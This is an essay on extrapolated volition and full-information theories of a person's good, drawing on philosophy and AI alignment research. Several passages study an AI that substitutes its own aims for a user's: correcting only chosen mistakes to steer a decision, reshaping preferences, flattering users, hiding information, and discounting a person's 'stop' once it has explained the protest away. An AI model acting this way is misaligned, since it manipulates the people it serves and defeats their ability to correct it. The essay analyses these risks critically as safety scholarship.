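Philosophers worked on a similar problem long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the relevant information available. Suppose a man wants to avoid dogs because one bit him when he was four. If he would lose that desire after repeatedly and vividly picturing how rarely dogs bite, the desire is irrational by Brandt's test.

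Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk to settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which is hard to notice in oneself. Milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body, history and surroundings, can imagine all of it vividly, and makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Something is good for Lonnie, roughly, if Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want it. Lonnie-Plus knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find the fluids and what will happen if Lonnie doesn't drink them, and he would want Lonnie to choose the fluids over the milk.

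Philosophers call these full-information theories. Muehlhauser and Helm recommended a closely related group, ideal preference theories, as a promising basis for the goals of a very powerful AI.

### What the informed self no longer needs

What Lonnie-Plus wants for himself can be a poor guide to what Lonnie needs, because full information removes some of the needs we are asking about. Suppose the AI wonders whether Fred should look inside the boxes before choosing. A Fred who already knows what is in them has no need to look, so if the AI went by what he wants for himself, it would conclude that Fred shouldn't look either. That is absurd, since Fred needs to look because he doesn't know. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy. It means explaining what is true of someone by what would be true of them under some condition, when the condition itself would change the answer.

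Railton avoids it by asking what the ideal self would want if he were to find himself in the actual person's place. His own example is close to the one about looking. The ideal self wants no more information, because he knows there is none left to get, but he may well want his ignorant self to seek some. This table applies both tests to Fred:

| Should Fred have... | What informed Fred wants for himself | What he wants for today's Fred |
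|---|---|---|
| box B, with the diamond? | Yes | Yes |
| a look inside both boxes? | No, he knows what is there | Yes |
| a detective novel? | No, he knows who did it | Yes |
| a treatise on crystals that takes years of study to follow? | Yes | No |

The repair gives sensible answers here, but it doesn't settle how Fred should get the diamond. If Fred still believes the diamond is in A, it would be irrational for him to want B. Informed Fred could want someone to tell him the truth, give him a groundless craving for B, or hand him B regardless. Railton allows for some of this by adding that Lonnie-Plus might only want Lonnie to act in a way that would satisfy the better desire. To choose between the methods, informed Fred has to consider how he would feel about being tricked if he were the uninformed Fred again.

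Railton and Yudkowsky may disagree about whether killing Steve would be good for Fred. Fred's ideal self, as Railton defines it, has more information and reasons better about means, but could still hate Steve. If it did, killing Steve might count as good for Fred. Railton accepts that some people might have an interest in things we find wrong or repulsive. He would rather call such desires morally bad than insist that they could never be part of anyone's good. Yudkowsky gets a different answer because he also takes into account Fred's wish to be a better person.

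The repair is least useful for the hunter-gatherer. His informed self might want him to have no wishes about AI and to keep hunting. That may be excellent advice for him, but it doesn't help decide what the code should be. Railton asks what would be good for a person, whereas CEV also depends on what the improved person thinks should happen to everyone else.

### The same facts in words or pictures

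The philosopher J. David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). You can present the same facts in words, numbers, photographs or a story, and each may affect a person's desires differently. Brandt wanted people to see the facts vividly, but there are many vivid ways to show them. If a person would want one thing after reading the figures and another after watching a film, there may be no single answer to what they would want if fully informed.

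Suppose Nora's milder drug carries a 5% risk of relapse. The AI can tell her that five patients in a hundred relapse, or that ninety-five stay well. It can show her a film of a relapse, or play her a recording of the piano as she would hear it after taking the stronger drug. None of these is false, and even if the AI shows her everything, it still has to decide what comes first and how long to spend on each part.

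The order can matter even when the contents don't. Imagine that Fred reads a book praising a simple life and a book of sea adventures. If he reads about the simple life first, the sailors strike him as vain and he stays at home. If he starts with the sailors, he is at sea before he opens the second book, and he reads it as a description of life on board. Write $L_1$ and $L_2$ for the effects of the two books on a reader. Then

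$$L_2(L_1(\text{Fred}))\neq L_1(L_2(\text{Fred}))$$

Both Freds have read the same two books, and they want different lives.

Railton thinks we can often say how a person's desires would change if they learned one more thing, and that we might get to the ideal self by adding up such small steps. But this works only if the order of learning makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". He also observes that people whose beliefs grow more alike tend to grow more alike in their desires, so everything the ideal self believes might together determine what he wants. The observation is weak support for this, because shared desires may lead to shared beliefs, as when sailors share beliefs about the sea because they all wanted to go there.

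Fred would choose box B whether he read a note, saw a photograph or looked inside. If Nora's choice depends on how the AI presents its information, the information alone doesn't determine what she would choose, which is a good reason to leave the choice with her.

### A thousand lives

Larger choices raise another problem. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable". To say which life would be best for Fred, the ideal Fred has to know what each possible life is like. Reading about a monk's life or a parent's may not be enough, so perhaps he has to live them all. Ten possible careers, ten places and ten partners make a thousand lives, which would take 80,000 years to live at eighty years each.

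Even if Fred had enough time to live the lives one after another, the earlier ones would affect how he experienced the later ones. Someone who remembers city life can't find out what it is like to grow up in a remote village with no idea that cities exist. Fred could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But no one knows how a person would react to a thousand lifetimes of memories arriving at once, and there is little reason to treat that reaction as the standard for Fred's good.

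The philosopher Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what someone can appreciate in a life depends partly on their personality. A shy person and a show-off don't get the same thing from a party, even if both know all the facts about it. An adviser who could appreciate every life from within would have to be "chameleon-like", a phrase Norlin (1995) discusses in a review of Rosati's paper. He could take up any point of view, but it is unclear which one he would use to compare the lives. Norlin doubts the argument, and it does seem to require more than we normally need to judge a life, since a man who hates crowds can reasonably decide against becoming a rock star without trying it.

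The objection is strongest against a theory that has to rank every possible life, and CEV could work without doing that. Yudkowsky suggests that it might provide only "emergency first aid", taking a limited set of measures that nearly all the likely extrapolations support. For example, an AI could establish that Fred doesn't want to die in a plague without working out whether he would be happier as a monk.

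### Why should Fred listen?

Even a perfect comparison of lives would leave Fred's original question unanswered. Rosati argues that a person's good has to connect with what they care about, and that the judgments of a fully informed self may not connect with it. You might learn that a much-altered version of you would like you to take up falconry, and still have no desire to do it. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu reports Rosati's complaint that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives. These theories then have trouble with people whose ideals conflict with those motives and who are asking what kind of person to become.

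Beaulieu replies by counting a person's ideals among their motives. This fits Fred and Steve well. Fred already has both his hatred and his hope of hating nobody, and that hope gives the improved Fred a claim on him. The reply is less useful for people who have no relevant ideal, or who have two that conflict.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, presses the question of authority with a man named David. He is unhappy abroad and feels like turning on the radio, though there is only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that music is good for him in itself, and not as a means to something else. Zhuang asks how we could know that the ideal David would want him to go:

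- If we can't know, David's good seems to rest on whatever David thinks is good for him, and the theory goes round in a circle.
- If we know because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that. We would also overlook people who would love music but have never heard any.
- If we know only that the ideal David would become a fan, this seems to do nothing for the actual David, who may feel nothing about music now.

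Railton has a decent reply to the worry about an indifferent David. The facts that Lonnie-Plus considers include Lonnie's existing tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. So if David could never enjoy music, the ideal David wouldn't send him to the festival, however much the ideal David enjoyed it himself. And if David would enjoy the festival once he got there, his present indifference isn't much of an objection.

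The point about David's state of mind is also a weaker objection to CEV than to Railton's view, because Yudkowsky wants the answer to come from people's minds. But an AI that acts on the wishes of a much-changed humanity still has to check whether actual people could share the new tastes.

Zhuang mentions that the philosopher Eden Lin sees no need for idealised people in a theory of welfare. That seems right in the case of the boxes. Fred wants the diamond and the diamond is in B, which already makes B the better box for him. Imagining a well-informed Fred is just a vivid way of saying so. Lin's view works less well in the case of Steve, because Fred's actual desires conflict.

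Philosophers also disagree about whether the ideal self's attitudes determine what is good for a person or only indicate it. Railton treats the ideal self as something like a measuring instrument. If the physical facts give a lump of uranium a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate, an ideally informed physicist will estimate one in five, but the estimate doesn't make it so. Similarly, facts about Lonnie make the clear fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus recommends them because of those facts. *On the limits of idealized values* describes an opposing view, idealizing subjectivism, on which a person's idealised attitudes make something valuable for them.

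If the ideal self is an instrument, we can sometimes check its readings independently. Lonnie might drink some water by chance, recover, and reach for it the next time he feels ill. Arbital gives the example of an AI that predicts how many grains of sand your brain would count on a beach, given enough knowledge and speed. The AI's prediction would match the actual number of grains, but you could also check that number by having someone else count. For most of the questions CEV would answer, nobody has proposed an independent way to check the answers.

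Yudkowsky gives the ideal self little authority. He writes that CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. He wants people to work out their own philosophy and doesn't want an AI to argue with them using the views of their future selves. Fred is therefore free to disagree with the result, but that is little comfort, since CEV would still act on it.

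### Who decides what counts as wiser?

An AI that extrapolates people needs some standard for what counts as an improvement. One reader suggested to Yudkowsky that a rare, wise individual's vision might be a better goal than everyone's combined. Yudkowsky asked how the AI could know what is wiser "if not by looking at your judgment of wisdom". If the programmers supplied their own standard and had the AI choose leaders by it, he thought, they would be taking over the world by proxy.

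But a person's present idea of wisdom may be poor. Suppose the hunter-gatherer Fred thinks that wisdom means agreeing with the elders. If the AI makes him wiser by that standard, he will agree with them even more. Yudkowsky proposes starting with changes that don't presuppose a standard of wisdom. The AI first asks what Fred would mean by "wiser" if he knew more and thought faster. It then makes this Fred wiser in that sense, asks him for his definition, and repeats the process while keeping track of how far it has gone. The AI can't start by asking what a wiser Fred would mean by "wiser", because it needs a definition before it can make him wiser. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an invented word, "flongy", which you couldn't define by asking how you would define it if you were flongier.

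This gives the person's present judgment a role, but a limited one. Knowing more isn't a neutral first step if the order of learning matters. And even if each version of a person approves of the next, the first may not approve of the last. Today's Fred might approve of a Fred who questions the elders. That Fred might approve of one who leaves the tribe, who might in turn approve of one who thinks tribes should not exist. Today's Fred could be appalled by that last Fred.

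Yudkowsky is also wary of giving today's Fred a veto over the result. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at America in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether slavery should end if this was where it led. A veto for the earlier self protects people's prejudices as well as protecting them from strange futures. Yudkowsky considers appointing a tolerant, broad-minded "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the outcome, but he leaves open whether this would be necessary.

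### Asking people which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) put the question to 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or what a Christian girl considering an abortion should do. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they would pay attention to in answering. It turned slogans into more specific considerations, such as helping a person see their situation as someone older would.

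Klingefjord and colleagues call one value wiser than another in a given context if a person who has learned to choose by the first no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what really mattered about the old one, or balance it against other things that matter. This definition is close to Yudkowsky's picture of growth, but it doesn't require a fixed endpoint or simulated people.

GPT-4 wrote stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three of the stories and said whether each character had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. They then ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that passes support along the arrows. If one person thinks A is wiser than B and another thinks D is wiser than A, D gains from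 both judgments.

Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed participants where their own value had ended up, between one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its place was fair. "Informed Autonomy", the value most often expressed by women who had had or considered an abortion, rose in the ranking as more participants' judgments came in, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This is only one value on one question, but it suggests that a group can recognize relevant experience without anyone naming the experts beforehand.

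The graph contained only one small cycle, in which following the arrows leads back to the starting value. Klingefjord and colleagues take the scarcity of cycles as a sign of coherence, but it is a modest one. The 85 values make 3,570 possible pairs, so with only 100 arrows there was limited chance for contradictions to appear.

The stories are a more serious weakness. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so a participant who said yes may have agreed with the change or may only have gone along with the story. A stronger test would give other participants an equally persuasive story in which the character changes in the opposite direction. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results and that people in other countries might judge differently. When they published the paper, they were training a model on a larger graph and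 didn't yet know whether users would prefer it.

The graph's arrows also reflect the majority's judgments about fictional characters. If most people think Fred would be wiser to value something else, but Fred has read the story and disagrees, the arrow doesn't show that his better-informed self would agree with them.

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add values and arrows, which people would check one at a time. That would give people more control than an AI that announced only its final conclusions. But it depends on people's judgments holding along a chain of arrows, and Klingefjord and colleagues have evidence for only a single step. A person also has to understand the values at both ends of an arrow to check it. The hunter-gatherer Fred could judge the first few arrows on the way to an AI's code, but after that he would have to trust the people,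 or the AI, further along.

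## How could serving someone's volition turn into replacing their aims?

A helper can end up serving its own aims without lying to Fred or wishing him harm. Even if it sincerely tries to work out his volition, its own preferences can affect which of his mistakes it corrects, how it fills in what he left unsaid, how it influences what he wants, or how much weight it gives his objections. In the notation for Fred, $U_H$ gradually replaces $U_F$, while the helper still calls the result his volition.

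### Choosing which mistakes to correct

Most people are wrong about many things, so an AI can steer them by correcting only some of their mistakes, even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to keep performing or take a teaching job. She values performing at 70 and teaching at 60. But her figure for performing is 20 too high because she overestimates what concerts will pay, and her figure for teaching is 30 too high because she overestimates how much she would enjoy it. If the AI corrects only her mistake about pay, she will choose teaching, although she would choose performing if it corrected both.

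| What the AI corrects | Performing | Teaching | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | 60 | Performing |
| Only the pay | 50 | 60 | Teaching |
| Only the enjoyment | 70 | 30 | Performing |
| Both | 50 | 30 | Performing |

An AI that favors steady incomes might correct only Nora's mistake about pay. It could then truthfully say that she chose teaching once she knew more. But she would have kept performing if she had known everything.

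Feelings raise the same problem. Yudkowsky considers a builder who has the AI extrapolate people's compassion but not their hatred. Many people would welcome the result, but the builder has decided for them which feelings are good. Yudkowsky prefers that the AI rely on people's own wish to be better, but he writes, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Someone still has to choose the procedure the AI starts with, and he accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final answers.

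Checking the results gives the builders another chance to impose their values. Arbital imagines ancient Greeks who build CEV, look at the future it recommends, and are horrified that it has no glorious deaths in combat. They would be tempted to override it. But if they refuse on principle to look, an error in their design could turn their world into paperclips.

### Filling in what a person leaves open

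Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on their pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and asks you for a pizza without saying which kind. Arbital uses this example to discuss what it would mean to help someone with circular preferences. You could bring whichever topping they would pick from all three, or let them choose. Bringing green peppers because those are your own favourite would be less helpful, since they would prefer any of the other three.

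Green peppers are an obvious substitution, but a helper can substitute its own preference more subtly. A helper who likes mushrooms asks, "Would you rather have mushrooms or onions?", hears "mushrooms", and stops asking. A helper who likes pineapple asks about pineapple and mushrooms instead. Each can quote the person's own answer, but the helper determined that answer by deciding which toppings to compare.

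Each participant in Cologne who filled such gaps with their own ideals affected one other person. If a single AI answers hundreds of millions of people, a slight preference for mushrooms could change what a whole country eats, even though no individual customer would have grounds to complain.

### Changing what the person wants

An AI can also change a person's aims to match what it provides. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

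It's hard to say which version of Alice the assistant should obey. If its developers train it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. Alice would then eat badly and be truly satisfied, though the Alice who asked for help would be horrified.

Carroll and colleagues represent this with a reward function $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and with it how the person rates what the AI does next. In one example, Bob initially rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates them at +100. If doing nothing counts as 0, the total over $n$ steps is

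$$-100+100(n-1)=100(n-2)$$

This is positive whenever $n$ is more than 2. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time make roughly this calculation. An AI that planned only one step ahead would not convert Bob, but such a short-sighted system may serve clickbait, because the resulting loss of trust comes later.

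One could instead judge everything by the values the person had at the start. That protects the original Bob, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist then, the AI would keep him one and pull him back whenever he had doubts. Serving people's initial values can even push them away from those values. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. The AI encourages him, he becomes a poet and hates it, and the AI keeps him at it because that is what he originally wanted.

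Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could follow when people's values change. They find that each one either risks harmful influence or can leave the AI doing almost nothing. They list CEV among the objectives that judge everything by one privileged set of values, and object that someone has to decide which set is correct. This is only partly fair to Yudkowsky, who wants people's own wishes to decide. CEV also depends on states of mind that people aspire to but can't reach, and on wishes about how one's own values should change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the first and has no direct way to express the second.

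Their most cautious objective allows a policy $\pi$ only if every state of mind the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{nothing}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

Opening both boxes for Fred would probably pass this test. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the two Bobs disagree about everything else.

We can't tell from the numbers whether a change is good. Someone who hates their first weeks of piano practice and later loves playing could have the same ratings as Bob, and most of us would be glad that a teacher had persisted. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story can make the influence in their own example seem desirable too. To distinguish the piano case from the conspiracy theory case, an AI needs to know what the person thought of the change before it happened, and whether the teacher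 was open about it.

### What happens in real conversations?

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, as when a user keeps asking the chatbot what is right and wrong.

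| What they measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that actions were actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in software development | under 1% |

Severe potential for distortion was rarer for value judgments and actions than for beliefs, though it still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations for each. At a hundred million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

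In one pattern, the chatbot wrote users' romantic messages in full, including the emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. Users seemed to send the messages with little or no change and come back for the next one. Some people who sent chatbot-drafted messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The chatbot had done what they asked but had still replaced part of what they wanted to say.

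In most cases where beliefs were at risk, the chatbot agreed too readily with what users already thought. It seldom invented falsehoods, and users often sought its agreement. This is closer to Alice's assistant, which keeps her happy, than to an AI that overrides people in the name of their volition. Conversations with moderate or severe potential also received more approval from users than average, so a company that trained its chatbot on approval alone would reward the problem. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply like to defer.

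Sharma and colleagues found no actual cases of distorted value judgments, but this is weak reassurance. Someone who regrets sending a text message may come back and say so, but someone whose values have shifted may see nothing to complain about. The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low for similar reasons. The ratings, which another Claude model made, are also rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels, so the model could often have confused "moderate" with "severe". Among conversations on which users gave feedback, the share that were worrying rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, and different people may have been giving feedback by the end.

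### Limiting what the person sees

People are more likely to notice that a helper is replacing their aims if they can see what it does. But even an AI with exactly the right aims may have reasons to hide things. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which a person and an AI want the same outcome but each sees only part of the situation. They find three reasons for the AI to limit what the person sees.

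The AI may know something it can't say. Suppose someone is looking at a list of ten versions of a program, and only the AI knows which will work on their computer. If the AI can't tell them, it helps by hiding the versions that won't work.

The AI may also try to learn what the person likes. For example, someone has to choose between two computers that differ only in the make of their processor, which hardly matters to them. The AI will choose machines for them later, so to find out whether they prefer ones built for graphics processing, it makes one of the two look like a graphics machine and watches which they pick.

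Emmons and colleagues prove that if the AI and the person can communicate freely, neither of these reasons requires the AI to hide anything. The AI can say which versions work and ask which machines the person prefers. In practice, talking takes time and people misunderstand each other, so some incentive to hide things remains.

The remaining reason is that people make mistakes, and talking doesn't remove it. Someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual would tell them which is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better, so its reader values the better setting at 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues assume, like the model of the hungry student, that people choose well more reliably when more is at stake. With $\beta=1$, the summary gives an expected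 value of

$$4\times\frac{e^4}{e^4+1}\approx 3.93$$

and the manual gives

$$\frac12\left(1\times\frac{e}{e+1}+7\times\frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right)\approx 3.86$$

People who read the manual get slightly worse results because they choose carelessly when they learn that the choice is worth only 1. An AI that aims to get them the best result will therefore hide the manual.

A good summary is usually welcome, but an AI that withholds information because of its own theory of how a person goes wrong may leave out what the person needs to discover that the theory is mistaken. Suppose an AI shows Fred only box B, because seeing both boxes would confuse him. If box A is his mother's sewing box, he may never learn that it was there. In a simulated choice between products, Emmons and colleagues found that an AI has a stronger reason to hide options the more it knows beyond what the person knows, which is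 a bad sign for very knowledgeable AIs.

Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the AI's policy can allow for what it hides. That person's beliefs will be less certain but not systematically wrong. This applies to Fred only if he knows that his helper sometimes hides boxes.

### When protest stops counting

Fred's last protection is to object. Some researchers hope to make a powerful AI listen to objections by leaving it uncertain about what people want. Such an AI has a reason to stop when Fred tells it to, because he may know something about his aims that it doesn't.

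Yudkowsky calls the flaw in this hope the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about Fred's aims also has a reason to learn about them. Once it has learned everything it can by observing him, it no longer expects to learn anything new from his "stop", so it loses its reason to defer. Like the robots with missing features, a fully updated AI can still be confident and wrong.

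Bayes' rule shows how a protest loses its force. Let "right" mean that giving Fred box B is what he wants. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{protest})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{protest})}=\frac{P(\text{protest}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{protest}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that it is right, odds of 999 to 1, and that Fred would certainly protest if it were wrong. If it expects only a 1% chance of a protest when it is right, his protest cuts the odds to about 10 to 1, and it should think again. But the AI believes that Fred wrongly thinks the diamond is in A, so it expects a 95% chance that he will protest even if it is right. His protest then cuts the odds only to 949 to 1. If the AI is certain that he would protest either way, his protest doesn't change the odds.

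The AI isn't reasoning badly here, since a confused Fred would object to box B. But if a theory says people are bound to resist what they truly want, no amount of resistance can count as evidence against it, even if the theory is false.

### Berlin and the "real" self

People reasoned this way about each other long before anyone worried about AI. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin contrasted freedom from interference with freedom to be one's own master. He thought both were genuine ideals, but that people had more often twisted the second into an excuse for tyranny.

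Berlin describes how someone who wants to be their own master may come to see themselves as divided between a rational self that ought to rule and unruly desires that ought to obey. They then call the rational part their "real" self. Others may go on to identify this self with something larger than the person, such as a church or a state, which claims to know what the person's real self wants and forces them to do it.

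Isaiah Berlin accepts that it can be right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. At most, he says, this implies that they wouldn't resist if they were as rational and wise as the person coercing them. It is a much bigger step to say that they already aim at the goal, through a hidden will that contradicts everything they say and do. Someone who takes that step can bully or torture people and claim to be acting on behalf of their "real" selves.

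Berlin distinguishes knowing what is good for someone, and even overriding their wishes to bring it about, from claiming that they have chosen it because it is good for them. He calls the second a "monstrous impersonation". The difference matters because someone who openly overrides you has to justify it, but if you secretly willed the outcome, nobody has coerced you and there is nothing to justify.

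This applies to "Fred wants box B" as well. The helper has good evidence for the claim, because Fred wants the diamond and can look inside, but it would still be wrong to say that Fred *chose* B. An honest helper who handed it over would tell him, "You asked for A, but I think you want the diamond, and it's in B," and Fred could answer. Nobody could have that conversation with the hunter-gatherer about a wish he can't understand, so it is much more tempting to say that he has already agreed.

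In a 1962 television interview, included on an Oxford web page about *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin warned that if all that matters to people is that authority comes from them or their representatives, how much it controls them will matter much less. They may not mind how much their rulers pry into their lives, so long as the rulers understand their interests. An AI that could compute everyone's volition would understand those interests better than any ruler in history, and so would have a better excuse for controlling people.

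### Does Yudkowsky avoid the impersonation?

Yudkowsky denies that CEV has any moral authority, so he doesn't ask people to defer to their better selves. If people dislike what it does, he says, the extrapolation might be mistaken, or a different starting procedure might have led to another result. He also wants people to eventually be able to replace the AI's predictions with a direct vote.

Yudkowsky also expects CEV's emergency first aid to be modest. If people chose to live under CEV for a while, he would like it to replace background rules like "you will age and grow weaker" with a few that anyone could learn, without arranging the details of people's lives.

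This largely answers Berlin's objection. Yudkowsky can tell someone who objects, "You disagree, and you may be right." But two difficulties remain.

Yudkowsky only guesses that people's extrapolated wishes would favour limited help, and the starting procedure wouldn't guarantee it. CEV can also coerce people. Yudkowsky had admitted that if 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to disenfranchise the rest, and a reader, Christian Rovner, said this worried him. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't rule it out by writing in a list of rights without taking over the world himself, and that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He could only suggest his Last Judge as a final check.

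That answer is honest about the coercion. He is less careful when he says that under CEV "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god". If an AI imposes a rule over the protests of most living people because it predicts that they would approve after centuries of growth, those people aren't in charge of their destiny in any ordinary sense. Saying that they are is close to the impersonation Berlin described.

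### Which safeguards block which route?

Four safeguards might prevent an AI from replacing people's aims. None of them is enough on its own.

| Safeguard | Choosing which mistakes to correct | Filling in gaps | Changing the person | Discounting protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change beliefs, leave aims alone | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Get the person's own approval for each kind of correction | Mostly | No | Yes, if it comes before the change | No |
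| Prefer visible and reversible acts | Partly | Mostly | No | Only if the person controls the undoing |
| Keep honesty fixed | Partly | Partly | Only where the change relies on deception | No |

An AI that corrects Alice's beliefs and leaves her aims alone won't set out to make her stop caring about her health. But it could still steer Nora by telling her only about the pay. Beliefs and aims are also hard to separate, since a true account of a poet's life might end someone's wish to become a poet. The rule has to leave people free to change their own aims, or the AI will hold them to the aims they had when it met them.

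If the person must approve each kind of correction, the builders no longer choose which kinds to make. Fred might welcome corrections about what is in the boxes, ask for help with his hatred of Steve, and forbid any tampering with his love for his sister. Yudkowsky tests his own proposals by asking what advice he would want terrorists to follow if they were building the AI, and he would presumably not want them to decide which of his feelings were errors. His procedure does check whether Fred would want a desire included, but it relies on the AI's prediction of Fred's answer. Fred's actual approval is better evidence, as long as the AI gets it before influencing him, because Bob, once converted, would approve of his conversion.

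Making a helper's acts visible and reversible works best as a safeguard against the helper filling gaps in a request in its own favour. If you bring green peppers, your friend can see them and send them back. An AI that shortens a list can say that it has hidden six versions and offer to show them, and one that provides a summary can attach the manual. These steps keep nearly all the benefit of simplifying. But the safeguard does little for Alice or Bob, because someone who no longer wants to reverse a change won't use the option to do so.

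*Position* argues that an AI may not trade honesty for other goods. Suppose an honest answer leads to a result worth 50 to a patient, and exaggerating a treatment's chances leads to one worth 65 because the patient then keeps taking the drug. If the AI subtracts 10 for dishonesty, the lie still scores higher, at 55. *Position* therefore makes honesty a constraint, so that the AI chooses the honest action with the best result. It calls flattery and paternalism mirror images, since flattery deceives people to win their approval and paternalism deceives them to improve their lives.

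This is the right rule for an AI that estimates volitions, because a clever enough AI could always find a wiser Fred who approves of the lie. Berlin would agree, since he held that deceiving people, even for their own benefit, treats their ends as less sacred than one's own. But an honest AI can still influence people. *Position* lets an AI choose its framing, emphasis and timing, as an honest clinician does, and Nora's decision may depend on those choices. *Position* also accepts that companies will enforce honesty only as strictly as customers tolerate, but it rules out asserting anything the AI represents as false.

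No safeguard in the table makes the AI heed a protest it has already explained away. Better estimates won't help, because the problem is that the AI trusts its estimate over the person's protest. A person's "stop" therefore has to work as a literal command, as in Shah's safeguard. Fred will sometimes go home without the diamond, but he will still be able to change his mind.

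## How do current AI systems treat requests that miss their aim?

People already give AI agents requests that are vague, incomplete or based on a mistake. The companies that build them publish documents describing how the agents should respond, and researchers have begun to measure what the agents do.

### What the developers want

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within limits OpenAI sets, a model should serve what people value, and instructions are usually the clearest signal of that.

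Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new text's warning that a model that only follows instructions literally fails in the cases its users didn't anticipate. The text also rejects a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because it puts its own judgment in place of the user's. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise this when appropriate. For example, it might point out that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should leave the choice to the user, even if it can predict what they would eventually choose. Berlin made nearly the same distinction between knowing what is good for someone and claiming that they have chosen it.

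Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is also a fairly easy case, since the writer can reread it in the morning.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, lists five things a helpful model should attend to: a person's immediate desires, their final goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their autonomy and their wellbeing. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but needn't fix them. If Claude won't do part of a task, it should say so instead of quietly handing over a weaker version.

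In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the draft is meant to guide the development of Microsoft's models from 2027. It therefore can't explain how any current model behaves.

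None of these documents mentions Fred, but they suggest how each company would want a model to treat him:

| Document | Likely response when Fred asks for box A | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Tell him the diamond is in B, then give him the box he chooses | A predicted decision isn't yet his decision |
| Anthropic's constitution | Much the same | The diamond is his final goal, but the choice is his |
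| Microsoft's draft code | Help him get the diamond only by permitted means | Human control comes before finishing the task |

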